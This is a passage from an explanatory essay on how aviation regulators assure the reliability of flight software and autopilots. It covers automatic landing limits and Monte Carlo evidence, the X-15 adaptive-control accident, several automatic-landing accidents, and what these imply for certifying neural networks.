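Fixing bugs as testers find them does not make it practical to reach the required reliability through testing, because the bugs that cause frequent failures appear early and the rare ones remain. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment in which one program's failure probability per input dropped from 0.98 to below 0.001 as testers went from one bug removed to six. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight after testers removed 23 bugs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

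Redundancy doesn't solve the testing problem for software, because programmers tend to go wrong on the same difficult inputs. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails once in a million runs, and the airplane follows the majority. If the versions run once a second and fail independently, two of them fail together at a rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, the hourly failure probability could be as high as 1 percent. Assuming independence works well for electronic parts in separate boxes. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and joint failures were far more common than independence would predict. An engineer would have to measure joint failures directly, which runs into the same testing problem.

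Cheap computing is a stronger challenge to the 1993 argument. On the same panel as Ford, Jon Damush of the avionics company uAvionix called for more use of simulation and "digital twins" (detailed computer models of a particular system). A million simulated airplanes could accumulate 4.6 billion hours in about six months. Testing a neural network this way would be expensive but not absurd.

The result would be a failure rate in the simulator, though. To apply it to the real airplane, engineers would have to know that the simulator leaves out no situation that causes failures more often than once in a billion hours. They can't learn that from the simulator. Saab's simulator fell short of a much less demanding standard when it missed part of how pilots behave in the real Gripen. Simulation is more persuasive where engineers have good models of the environment, so what testing can show depends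 partly on the argument's third condition, a known environment.

### Assurance levels instead of failure rates

Regulators therefore rely on development assurance levels for software instead of a measured failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard, which offers no guidance on predicting software reliability from development data because available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* reports that an official of Britain's Civil Aviation Authority admitted nobody could fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, an airliner with computerized flight controls.

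The obvious objection is that a careful process doesn't prove a failure rate either. Littlewood and Strigini put this in numbers. Suppose a development method has produced n products and all of them met the target. Someone who began with no opinion about the method should then give the next product a probability of

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

of meeting it too. After ten successes out of ten, that's 11/12, which leaves about an 8 percent chance that the next product misses the target. Even this is generous, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones and that somebody knows the old ones really met the target.

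Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after a system runs for 1,000 hours without failing, someone with no prior opinion of it should expect a 50 percent chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. They could conclude from such a test that the system will probably last a million hours only if they already believed it almost as strongly. A mathematical proof helps more, but it applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Combining different kinds of evidence raises confidence, but in their view not enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

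They consider it unreasonable to exempt software from the numerical requirements that engineers apply to everything else. They also don't find 10⁻⁹ excessive, since they estimate that it means about a one-in-ten chance of the failure occurring at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

If they are right, nobody had shown that conventional flight software would meet the 10⁻⁹ rate when regulators approved it. The autopilot precedent then involves less proof than people sometimes suppose, and a network's developers can fairly complain if critics demand a measured rate only from them. But traceability still lets a reviewer who reads a requirement and its code find mistakes that no test has triggered, and explain why the code should work in untested situations. A network's developers need a replacement for this review. The FAA doesn't consider the process for conventional software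 sufficient, and expects that networks will need new assurance methods.

### The X-15 and adaptive control

All of this assumes that the system in service is the one engineers examined. Adaptive control breaks that assumption. It had a serious trial in the 1960s on the X-15, a rocket plane that could fly above 350,000 feet, where there is almost no air for its control surfaces to act on. As the plane descended, the aerodynamic forces rose so much within minutes that no fixed gain could suit the whole flight.

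The pilot selected the gains on two of the three X-15s. According to Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, only the third, X-15-3, had the MH-96, a Honeywell controller that adjusted its own gains. The MH-96 raised the gain until the loop came close to instability, where a small oscillation appears, and lowered it again if the oscillation grew. In terms of the bank-angle hold, it kept K near 11 however strong the ailerons became, without needing an airspeed measurement. The system was reliable over dozens of flights and helped most during reentry, when conditions changed fastest.

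On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took X-15-3 to 266,000 feet. According to NASA (2015), the trouble began when the commercial motor in a newly added wing-pod experiment arced in the thin air and disturbed the airplane's electronics. Adams got conflicting information from failing systems, and an important instrument didn't show which mode it was in. Ground controllers didn't tell him about the faults because they assumed he knew more than they did. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) puts the loss of control at 230,000 feet and nearly Mach 5.

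The airplane came out of its spin and into a steep dive, which Adams might have survived. But the MH-96 had begun to oscillate with the control surfaces at their limits, and it failed to lower the gain as the air thickened. According to The Aviationist's *That Time an X-15 Rocket Plane Entered Hypersonic Spin at Mach 5* (2017), the pitching grew until aerodynamic forces broke the airplane apart, killing Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the first and only loss of a crew in a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

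One accident with so many causes is poor evidence that adaptive control is too dangerous to use, but it does indicate what kind of analysis was missing. NASA's investigators explained the oscillation with describing functions, a classical method that treats a saturated actuator as if it responded to a single sine wave. Engineers already had this method when the X-15 was flying. Jeb Orr, one of the investigators, thought modern designers who relied only on simulation might have missed the problem.

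Later researchers tried to design adaptive controllers that they could analyze from the start. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the accident in a computer model and then designed a replacement controller with a proof of stability. Such proofs typically use a Lyapunov function, a measure of total error that is somewhat like energy. The designer shows that this measure can never increase in a model of the airplane.

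NASA took a more cautious approach with the Space Launch System, its large Moon rocket. Its engineers kept a conventional controller with fixed gains and added an adaptive part that raises the overall gain when the rocket strays too far from its intended attitude and lowers it when unwanted vibrations appear. They chose a simple algorithm directly related to classical stability margins. In 2013 they tested it on an F/A-18 fighter made to respond like the rocket, flying more than 100 simulated launch trajectories. A controller can therefore change in flight and still be analyzable, at least when it changes only a few numbers by a known rule.

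### Learned and learning AI

The FAA draws a related distinction between "learned" AI, which is trained beforehand and stays fixed in service, and "learning" AI, which continues to change while it operates. A manufacturer can assess a version of learned AI before release and then monitor it in use. Nobody can assess every version of learning AI in advance, so the safety case has to cover the learning process itself. The FAA regards this as a research topic and suggests it may require new regulations, for instance on active monitoring or repeated certification.

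Developers seem to accept the restriction for now. Van Dijk ruled out learning in flight because he would then have "no idea how to prove anything about it anymore". The MH-96 adjusted a few gains, whereas a network that learned in flight might change thousands of weights, none with a meaning an engineer could check. Freezing the network keeps it from changing after approval, but its weights still don't correspond to any requirement.

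The FAA classes a network as learned AI even if the manufacturer collects data from its fleet, retrains the network on the ground and installs a new version, say, every month. It expects safety assurance for each version. Durand hoped in 2025 that manufacturers could one day update models periodically without full recertification, but said that regulators and industry still had to work out how.

It is hard to show that a frequently retrained system is safe by counting flight hours. If 1,000 aircraft each fly ten hours a day, a version that lasts a month accumulates 300,000 hours. If it never fails in that time, the manufacturer can claim with about 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁵ per hour, but the target for catastrophic failures is 10⁻⁹. The manufacturer could also count the hours flown by earlier versions if it showed that retraining had changed nothing important,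 but that would require some way to analyze the weights.

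## A bounded task in a known environment: automatic landing

Automatic landing gives an autopilot more authority than any other routine task, and manufacturers get it approved largely with evidence from simulations. They can do this because regulators have defined a good landing in numbers and accept standard models of the wind, the radio beams and the ground.

The airplane finds the runway with the instrument landing system (ILS), a set of radio transmitters at the airport. One transmitter, the localizer, stands beyond the far end of the runway and sends out two tones. For an approaching airplane, the 90-hertz tone is stronger to the left of the centerline and the 150-hertz tone is stronger to the right, so the difference in strength shows how far the airplane has strayed sideways. A second transmitter marks a path down to the runway, normally at three degrees. Near the ground the autopilot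 also needs a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off whatever is below.

The German accident investigation bureau, BFU, describes the end of an automatic landing on a Boeing 777. At about 50 feet the airplane begins to flare, raising its nose to slow the descent. The autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, brings the engines to idle between 50 and 25 feet. After touchdown the autopilot steers along the localizer beam with the rudder and the nosewheel.

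A simple control law for the flare makes the sink rate shrink as the airplane gets lower:

commanded sink rate = 3 + height / 5

with height in feet and sink rate in feet per second. An airplane flying at 230 feet per second (136 knots) down a three-degree path sinks at about 12 feet per second, so this law can take over smoothly at 45 feet. If the airplane follows the command exactly, it reaches the ground after

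t = 5 × ln(12 / 3) ≈ 6.9 seconds

having covered about 1,600 feet. If the radio altimeter reads three feet too low, the flare starts earlier and flattens out more, and the airplane touches down about 200 feet farther along. A designer can work this out without flying anything. The equation doesn't include a gust at 20 feet, though, or a hill in front of the runway.

### The touchdown limits

CS-AWO, the European rulebook for low-visibility operations, sets limits on what counts as an acceptable automatic landing. EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) lists five ways a landing can go wrong and gives an acceptable probability for each.

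| Limit exceeded | Average probability per landing | With one variable at its worst |
|---|---|---|
| Touchdown less than 60 m past the threshold | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Touchdown too far along the runway | 10⁻⁶ (beyond 823 m) | 10⁻⁵ (beyond 914 m) |
| Outboard landing gear more than 21 m from the centerline | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Load above the structural limit | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Bank so steep that a wingtip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

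The rule assumes a runway 150 feet wide, so a wheel 21 meters (70 feet) from the centerline is only five feet from the edge. For the structural load, an applicant can show that the airplane descends at no more than 10 feet per second at touchdown, or the certified limit if that is higher, and that the sideways load stays within its own limit.

In the first column of probabilities, weight, wind and all other variables vary as they would in service. In the second, the applicant fixes one variable at its most unfavorable value and lets the rest vary. The second column is needed because a dangerous condition may be too rare to affect the average much. Suppose an airplane lands at its most tail-heavy loading once in 10,000 landings and then overshoots the touchdown zone one time in 200. That adds only 5 × 10⁻⁷ to the average, but anyone aboard a flight loaded that way faces a risk hundreds of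 times higher than the second column's limit. For wind, EASA replaces the second column with a calculation based on how often pilots land when the reported wind is that unfavorable.

The FAA uses almost the same limits and narrows the task further. Once the airplane is on its final approach path below 1,000 feet, the system must prevent anyone from changing that path with the autopilot engaged, except by starting an automatic go-around. In a go-around, the airplane abandons the landing and climbs away. This makes the task easier to bound, because the system doesn't have to complete every landing it starts.

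### What a hundred landings can show

According to EASA, manufacturers have typically flown about 100 test landings. Suppose that all of them stay within the limits. If each landing has a probability p of exceeding one, the largest p that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence follows from

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

The flights therefore show only that no more than about 3 percent of landings go wrong, which is 30,000 times the permitted average. To support 10⁻⁶ by flying alone, the manufacturer would need

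n = ln(20) / 10⁻⁶ ≈ 3 million

landings without a single exceedance. One test airplane making ten landings a day would take about 820 years. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each making five automatic landings a day, could do it in about 20 months, but somebody would have to approve the system first.

Counting only the successful landings discards most of what the test flights measure. If engineers also record where each landing touched down, they can estimate the average and the spread, and work out how far the limits are from that average. EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.115 Performance demonstration* (2022) uses a hypothetical airplane that touches down on average 1,500 feet past the threshold, with a standard deviation of 220 feet. The far limit, 2,700 feet (823 meters) past the threshold, is about 5.5 standard deviations beyond that average. If the touchdown points follow a normal distribution (a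 bell curve), the airplane lands beyond the limit about once in 40 million landings.

This result is fragile. A sample of 100 landings leaves the standard deviation uncertain by roughly 15 percent. If the true value were 256 feet, the probability would be about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, which is over the limit. The bell curve is also an assumption. If one landing in 1,000 met an unusual wind that doubled the standard deviation to 440 feet, those landings alone would bring the probability to about 3 × 10⁻⁶, and 100 test landings would have a 90 percent chance of including none of them. To rule this out, engineers need to know how often each kind of wind occurs, which they learn from weather records rather than test flights.

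### Simulating the other landings

To make its case, the applicant uses the wind statistics in a Monte Carlo simulation that runs faster than real time. For each landing, a computer draws a weight, a center of gravity, a wind and a beam error from their expected distributions. It also varies the equipment within its manufacturing tolerances, since no two autopilots have exactly the same gains. It then simulates the landing and records whether the airplane stayed within the limits.

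EASA's *Signal-in-space models for approach and landing simulation and fault analysis* (2022) gives the beam errors to simulate. At the threshold, the beam of a localizer good enough for landing in fog is offset from the centerline by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1.5 meters, compared with 3.5 meters for a localizer of the most basic grade. The model adds random noise to make the beam waver during the approach. It also covers faults, in which the beam drifts steadily until the airport's monitoring equipment reacts. The applicant has to find the starting time and drift rate that together push the airplane furthest off course. The results hold only near the ground, and a demonstration with one kind of radio guidance may not be valid for another.

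The terrain matters because the radio altimeter measures height above the ground directly below the airplane. Regulators ask applicants to examine a gently sloping runway, a runway behind a six-meter sea wall, and a runway on a hilltop where the ground climbs at 12.5 percent until 60 meters before the threshold. Over that hillside, the airplane in the flare example would sink at 12 feet per second while the ground rose toward it at 29, so its height above the ground would shrink at 41 feet per second, more than three times the true sink rate. A control law that treated this as the true sink rate would flare much too hard.

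A designer can derive the landing autopilot's stability margins from equations, but not the probability of a bad touchdown. Mumm, Löbl and Holzapfel (2016), in *Failure Probability Analysis of an Automatic Landing System for a General Aviation*, examined a system that their institute in Munich had developed for a small airplane. They write that the airplane, actuators, controller and weather together are too nonlinear and complex for a formula to give the failure probability directly.

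Plain Monte Carlo would need millions of runs to measure a rate near 10⁻⁶, so they used a shortcut called subset simulation. To study the bank angle at touchdown, for example, the computer simulates 500 landings and picks out the tenth with the steepest bank. It then generates new landings that are at least as bad as those, again picks out the worst tenth, and continues. Each step is ten times rarer than the one before, so six steps reach

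0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶

with a few thousand simulated landings. The team found that the bank angle would exceed 3.6 degrees about once in a million landings, compared with a limit of 5 degrees. The probability estimate has a standard error of about a third. The study demonstrates the method better than it demonstrates the landing system, because the team cut off the wind distribution at 5 knots for this evaluation and had not yet included errors in the aerodynamic model.

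Automatic landing complicates the historical premise that every extension of authority rested on an analyzable control law. The feedback loops of a landing autopilot are analyzable, but engineers get the touchdown figures that regulators ask for by sampling simulated landings. They could run the same simulations with any controller, including a neural network. Obtaining the figures therefore depends much more on the bounded task and the known environment than on the control law. Analyzing the loops still helps, because a loop that engineers know to be stable and smooth is less likely to behave unexpectedly between the sampled cases.

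Engineers use the real landings mainly to check the simulator, comparing the recorded path, speed and touchdown point with the simulated ones. The FAA wants applicants to aim for test flights in the strongest steady winds that the simulation assumes, typically at least a 25-knot headwind, a 15-knot crosswind and a 10-knot tailwind. Because such winds may not occur during testing, regulators may accept four landings at 80 percent or more of the wind limit. In that case, EASA also wants close agreement between flight and simulation, and evidence that the system still has some performance margin at the full limit.

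Regulators rely less on such a model at higher airports, where thin air makes an airplane land faster and respond differently. Test landings at an airport 5,000 feet above sea level, combined with simulation, can support approval up to 8,000 feet. Test landings at 9,000 feet can support approval only up to 10,000 feet, and at 11,000 feet or above, regulators give no credit for simulation.

### An environment arranged for the machine

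The models are accurate partly because people maintain airports to match them. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards for the beams, and technicians test them with regular calibration flights. Monitors at the airport also check the signal. In EASA's model, the monitor of a localizer built for the lowest visibility reacts within two seconds once the beam has shifted by six meters. For a localizer of the most basic grade, the limits are 10.5 meters and ten seconds. An applicant may assume that the best installations transmit false guidance in one landing out of two billion.

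Aircraft and vehicles near the antennas can reflect or block the beam, so controllers keep them out of certain areas in fog. The German rules that BFU cites prohibit other aircraft from being where they could distort the signal once an arriving airplane is within two nautical miles of the runway. Airports with awkward terrain before the runway may need a separate evaluation for each type of airplane. The flight manual lists the winds, elevations and slopes that the approval covers. AI regulators would call such a list an operational design domain, the declared conditions in which a system is designed and shown to work.

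The environment is therefore known in roughly the way a factory floor is. People don't control the wind, but they have arranged much of the rest. Wider spacing between aircraft costs money and causes delays because it allows fewer takeoffs and landings per hour, and controllers reduce it when the weather improves.

### Bent beams at Munich and Sydney

On 3 November 2011, a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 approached Munich with 147 passengers. Visibility was two kilometers and the cloud base was at 300 feet. The airline's manual recommended an automatic landing in such weather, but the airport no longer had to space its traffic to protect the radio beam that guides landing aircraft. The crew chose an automatic landing and did not tell the controllers.

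A tower controller working through delays from the morning's fog let a smaller jet take off before the 777 landed. The jet was in front of the localizer antenna when the 777 crossed the runway threshold. BFU (2018) found that this disturbed the signal and led the 777 off course just before touchdown. All three of the 777's receivers picked up the same distorted signal, so comparing them did not reveal the error. The disturbance was too short for the airport's monitors to register. The 777's autopilot had its own monitor for this kind of interference, but it still followed the distorted signal.

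The airplane banked 3.5 degrees to the left and touched down 420 meters past the threshold, well within the limits for distance along the runway. The captain pressed the go-around buttons at about the time the left wheels touched, but ground contact had disabled the automatic go-around. The autopilot was still engaged and kept steering left, and the pilots' first rudder inputs had no effect. According to the BFU, the airplane left the runway at 123 knots, and the pilots' force on the pedals then disconnected the autopilot. The airplane got about 40 meters from the centerline before it swung back across the runway and stopped in the grass on the other side, without injuries to anyone.

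EASA accepts a probability below 10⁻⁶ that the outer wheels get more than 21 meters from the centerline at speeds above 40 knots. This limit applies to approved systems that steer after touchdown in the lowest visibility and must keep working after a failure. It assumes that the beam behaves as modeled, so Munich doesn't prove it wrong. The assumption of one false signal in two billion landings doesn't cover Munich either, because it applies to the signal as transmitted and not to distortion by a passing jet. The calculation was made for a protected runway, which the one at Munich was not.

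The same thing had happened at Manchester in 2004, with a better outcome. A departing jet disturbed the localizer while a Boeing 757 was flaring, and the 757 rolled unexpectedly. Controllers had canceled the low-visibility procedures shortly before, but nobody had told the crew. According to *Boeing 757-3CQ, G-JMAA, 23 November 2004*, a summary by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, the captain disconnected the autopilots and landed safely.

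BFU thought crews worldwide should routinely tell controllers when they plan an automatic landing without low-visibility procedures in force. A more recent case suggests that telling them isn't enough. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *767 freighter descended below glideslope after signal interference from taxiing aircraft* (2026) describes a practice automatic landing at Sydney in September 2025. The crew had announced their plan and assumed that controllers would keep the area in front of the glide path antenna clear. Controllers didn't have to do so in such good weather, and two Airbus A380s taxied through the area. The autopilot took the 767 below the proper path and warned the crew that it was working in a degraded mode, but the pilots continued the approach. By the time they disconnected the autopilot and leveled out, the airplane was about 1,000 feet too low.

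In all three cases the crew expected the automation to cope or the controllers to protect the beam, but nothing in the cockpit showed directly whether the beam was protected. A known environment helps a pilot only if somebody can tell, during the landing, whether the airport still matches the model. Boeing plans a 767 software change in 2027 to address this kind of glide path error.

### A false height at Amsterdam

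Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, was approaching Amsterdam on 25 February 2009. The terrain and the beam were normal, but the airplane's left radio altimeter malfunctioned. At 1,950 feet its reading jumped to minus 8 feet, according to the Dutch Safety Board's *Persverklaring 4 maart GB*, a press statement from the following week.

The autothrottle, which used that reading, had a "retard flare" mode that reduced thrust to idle just before touchdown. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives notes that this mode normally starts only below 27 feet. The reading of minus 8 met that condition, and the other conditions, including the flap setting, were also met. The engines went to idle while the autopilot continued to follow the glide path. The airplane slowed until it stalled, and it crashed short of the runway. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) counted nine dead and 120 injured.

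Dekker (2023), in *Human factors report*, notes that no light or message alerted the crew to the altimeter fault, and that no cockpit indication was unique to the retard flare mode. The pilots' manuals had no procedure for the fault.

The environment at Amsterdam hadn't departed from any model, but an automatic system detects its surroundings only through its sensors, so a false reading can have the same effect as a real change. Each rule in the autothrottle made sense for an airplane that really was below 27 feet. An airplane can't fall almost 2,000 feet in a moment, so a check for such a drop could have rejected the reading, but somebody would have had to think of it beforehand. Saab had the same difficulty with the Gripen.

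Radio altimeters later faced a problem that did come from outside, when American telephone companies began building 5G networks on frequencies close to those the altimeters use. The altimeters' designers had assumed there would be little transmission on neighboring frequencies, and some receivers could not be relied on to filter it out. Before any accident occurred, the FAA prohibited automatic landings and some other operations at airports where it thought interference was possible, unless operators could show that their altimeters would tolerate it. The altimeters and airplanes had not changed, but a decision in another industry had made the designers' model of the environment out of date, and someone in aviation has to notice when that happens.

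### How wide a bounded task can be

The autopilots described so far land on a runway that a pilot has chosen. Garmin's Autoland also chooses the airport. It is for emergencies in light aircraft, such as when the pilot loses consciousness, and a passenger can start it with one button. The system compares airports within reach on factors such as weather, terrain, fuel and runway length. Then it flies to the one it has selected, announces by radio what it will do, lands and brakes to a stop. In May 2020, the Piper M600/SLS became the first airplane with Autoland to be certified, according to Aviation Today.

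Wes Ryan, then the FAA's lead for unmanned and pilotless technology, said in a webinar that the key to certifying Autoland was "to bound where it can be used and how it can be used." He described emergency use as a first step toward more regular and critical use of such technology. He thought Autoland was the closest thing to artificial intelligence that had begun to appear in new aircraft systems.

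Autoland's task is much wider than following a beam, but most of it still has clear limits. The task begins when someone presses the button or the system detects an unresponsive pilot, and it ends when the airplane has stopped. The radio messages follow a script, and the system doesn't have to understand a controller's answer. But it does depend on controllers and other pilots, who are again part of its environment, to hear the announcement and clear the runway.

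The choice of airport is the hardest part to bound. Suppose one airport is 8 minutes away with a short runway and a crosswind, and another is 20 minutes away with a long runway and calm air. The better choice depends on how ill the pilot is, and designers can't define it by a measurable limit. But they can avoid most of this problem by first ruling out every runway that is too short, too windy or out of reach. If all the remaining choices are safe, picking the second-best one does little harm. The airports are also in a database, so engineers can check runway lengths and approach paths before any flight. This approach fails when no airport meets the requirements, for example when fog covers the whole region.

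Restricting the system to emergencies also lowers the standard it has to meet to be worth having. Suppose passengers need it on one flight in a million, and it fails one time in a hundred. It would then fail them once in 100 million flights, and in the 99 emergencies where it worked, most of the people on board would probably have died without it. The makers of airliner systems can't reason this way, because the FAA doesn't let them count in their favor that only a fraction of landings are automatic. It expects an automatic landing to be at least as safe as an ordinary manual landing by a pilot who can see the runway.

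The restriction makes it harder to follow Ryan's path from emergencies to routine use, because emergencies are too rare to produce much data. At 95 percent confidence, one successful rescue rules out only failure rates above 95 percent, and ten in a row rule out only rates above about 26 percent. Evidence for regular use would have to come mostly from test flights and simulation, and the simulation has to cover the approaches, terrain and weather at every airport Autoland might select.

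## Objections from the aviation record

Automatic landing fits the three-condition argument fairly well, but much of aviation history doesn't. Autopilots flew for decades before anyone analyzed them, and airliners may owe more of their safety to experience than to analysis. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a control law short enough to fit on an index card contributed to the deaths of 346 people. Human pilots have more authority than any autopilot, although nobody has ever written down a control law for a human pilot.

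### Autopilots before control theory

In June 1914, at a safety competition near Paris, the American inventor Lawrence Sperry flew past the judges with his hands in the air while his mechanic walked out along a wing. Sperry's stabilizer used gyroscopes as a level reference, and when the airplane tilted, it moved the controls to level it. Engineers had not yet defined gain margin, so nobody had calculated it for the device.

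Much of the theory that engineers now use came from outside aviation. In 1922, Nicolas Minorsky published an analysis of automatic steering for ships. He explained why a steering device should respond to how fast the ship is turning as well as how far it is off course. The roll-rate term in a wing leveler serves the same purpose. Harry Nyquist developed his 1932 stability test, the basis for gain and phase margins, for telephone amplifiers. Autopilot makers, meanwhile, worked largely by trial and error. Sperry's autopilots of the 1930s had valves that set how quickly the controls responded, and crews adjusted them by feel.

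Some of the mathematics did exist in 1914, however. In 1877 the Cambridge mathematician Edward Routh had published a test that works for the bank-angle hold in the earlier example, whose edge of stability came from the equation

0.1s³ + 1.1s² + s + K = 0

For a cubic equation with positive coefficients, Routh's test requires the product of the two middle coefficients to exceed the product of the two outer ones:

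1.1 × 1 > 0.1 × K

George Bryan published equations for the motion of an airplane in 1911. Sperry's generation mainly lacked the numbers to put into such equations, for instance how fast a particular airplane rolls for each degree of aileron.

| Step | Control theory | Limits on the task | Model of the environment | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sperry's stabilizer, 1914 | Routh and Bryan had published, but designers tuned by trial | Keep the airplane level | None | The pilot |
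| Interwar autopilots | Minorsky on ships, Nyquist on amplifiers; little use in aircraft | Hold an attitude or heading, well above the ground | Pilots' experience of rough air | A pilot with time to recover |
| Radio-coupled approach, 1940s and 1950s | Frequency-response methods that spread during the Second World War | Follow two radio beams down to a minimum height | Standards for the beams, few statistics on wind near the ground | A pilot who took over to land |
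| Automatic landing, 1960s | Stability margins, simulation and failure calculations | Touch down within numerical limits | Statistical models of wind and beam errors | Redundant autopilots |

The last column has the best reply to this objection. Early autopilots could do without analysis because the pilot made up for their faults. If an autopilot starts to rock the airplane at 5,000 feet, the pilot has plenty of time to switch it off. Alves and colleagues point out that today's autopilots still depend largely on this safeguard.

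Landing in fog was different, because a pilot who takes over at 50 feet may not be able to see the runway. In the 1960s British regulators set a target of no more than one fatal accident in 10 million automatic landings. Suppose an autopilot breaks down once in 1,000 hours, and a breakdown is fatal only in the last 30 seconds before touchdown. With a single autopilot, the probability of a fatal breakdown on each landing is

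10⁻³ × 30 / 3,600 ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁶

which is about 80 times the target. If the airplane has three autopilots and the majority wins, two of them have to break down in those 30 seconds:

3 × (8.3 × 10⁻⁶)² ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁰

Three autopilots that vote easily meet the safety target, but the calculation only covers equipment that fails independently. If the control law flares badly in a tailwind, all three autopilots will make the same mistake, and voting can't catch it. Engineers therefore had to examine the control law itself through analysis and simulation.

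The historical premise holds only for cases where pilots could no longer compensate for a bad control law. In those cases, engineers analyzed the law. This describes automatic landing, but the original premise covered every extension of the autopilot's authority. Sperry's control law was analyzable, but he tuned it by trial. If nobody analyzed it, the fact that it could be analyzed can't explain why anyone trusted the device, so it doesn't support the original premise.

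### Downer's argument from service experience

Passengers between the wars also accepted risks that nobody would tolerate now. In *Book Review*, an appraisal of Carl Macrae's *Close Calls*, Downer reports 51 fatal commercial accidents in 1929, about one for every million miles flown. At that rate, today's traffic would produce more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year.

In *Rational Accidents*, John Downer (2024), who studies technology and risk at the University of Bristol, disputes the usual explanation for the improvement. He argues that tests and calculations could never establish reliability as high as a new airliner's, although regulators present them as doing so in advance, and that the industry achieves this reliability by other means.

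Downer's argument in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) starts from the fact that engineers can't directly test for a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. They test the parts and combine the results in a model, usually one that gives credit for redundancy. They have to judge whether each test resembles real flying in every way that matters, and no procedure can show that they have thought of every way. Downer gives the example of bird strikes. Engineers run a jet engine at full power and fire birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones lose moisture, but experts still disagree about what kind of bird to use, how many, and how fast to fire them.

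A simple redundancy calculation treats an airplane's engines as independent, but in June 1982 a Boeing 747 flew through volcanic ash near Java and all four of its engines stopped. The crew restarted them. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) opens with that flight and argues that ambiguity about whether parts fail independently makes predictions about redundancy imperfect.

Small mismatches between a test and the real world rarely matter when the required reliability is modest. At 10⁻⁹ they dominate. Suppose an analysis puts the failure rate at 10⁻⁹ per hour, but there is one chance in 1,000 that it contains a wrong assumption and the true rate is 10⁻⁵. The rate to expect is then

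0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸

which is eleven times the calculated figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so refining the calculation until it gives 10⁻¹² would barely help.

Yet airliners are about as reliable as the calculations predict. Downer's explanation is that regulators rely mainly on history. They look at how earlier airplanes performed, decide that the changes won't make the new one less reliable, and assume it will do about as well.

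Aviation's approach to certification only works if designs change slowly. Manufacturers put fly-by-wire controls and composite materials into airliners only after decades of use in military aircraft, although both promised large savings. The industry also spends heavily on investigating failures, then corrects the designs. When De Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke apart in the air in the 1950s, investigators traced the fault to stress around the corners of openings in the cabin, which pressure tests had failed to reveal. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since.

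Downer's main test case is Concorde, which departed from the standard airliner design in its wings, materials and cruising altitude. It made only about 50,000 flights and had one fatal crash, which Downer takes as evidence that it was roughly ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners. The crash counts against Concorde, but a single crash can't establish a factor of ten. An airplane that averages one crash per million flights would still have a 5 percent chance of crashing at least once in 50,000.

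The historians of engineering Walter Vincenti and Edward Constant answer doubts like Downer's by arguing that engineers want things that are useful, and that most of what they build works most of the time. Downer accepts this for ordinary engineering but points out that an airliner must be far more reliable than that.

A more specific difficulty is that service records are too short to verify the rates of very rare failures. Suppose 5,000 airliners of one family each fly 3,000 hours a year for 20 years, or 300 million hours in total. If all their systems together cause fatal accidents at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, about 30 such accidents should occur, so the record can confirm or refute that figure. A single kind of failure with a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour should occur only 0.3 times on average. Even if it never occurs, the record shows with 95 percent confidence only that its rate is below 10⁻⁸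 per hour. Experience can therefore support an airplane's overall safety, but engineers have to calculate whether one function in it is safe enough.

Experience with an old design is also relevant to a new one only if the two are alike in the ways that matter, and judging that takes analysis. The National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) describes manufacturers using both experience and analysis. New ideas have to "earn their way" onto the airplane and then pass component, ground and flight tests, while engineers study what went wrong in earlier models. Another National Academies report warns that most systems for collecting safety data cannot identify hazards that arise from an unusual combination of individually harmless factors.

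The introduction of automatic landing fits Downer's account quite well, though it looks at first like a counterexample because no airline had a record of automatic landings in fog when regulators first had to approve them. The British Trident airliner made its first automatic touchdown with passengers in June 1965, but its crews didn't get permission to land in very thick fog until the early 1970s. In between, pilots made automatic landings in weather clear enough for them to watch the runway and take over.

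Analysis and experience probably depend on each other more than Downer's contrast suggests. To learn from an accident, engineers need to find the cause and fix it without disturbing everything else. If a landing autopilot flares badly over a hillside, they can change one term in its control law and calculate the effect elsewhere. But retraining a neural network on pictures of hillsides may also change its behavior over flat ground, so their earlier experience there becomes somewhat less useful.

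Downer's argument is discouraging for fast-changing AI in a way the three-condition argument is not. Researchers may one day learn to analyze neural networks thoroughly, but no analysis can supply a service record for a new design. In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer writes that making a fundamentally different design as reliable as existing ones would mean starting almost from the beginning. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, expects accidents from mistaken engineering beliefs to be more likely in highly innovative systems. A developer who replaced the whole design every year would have to start over each time, however many people used each version.

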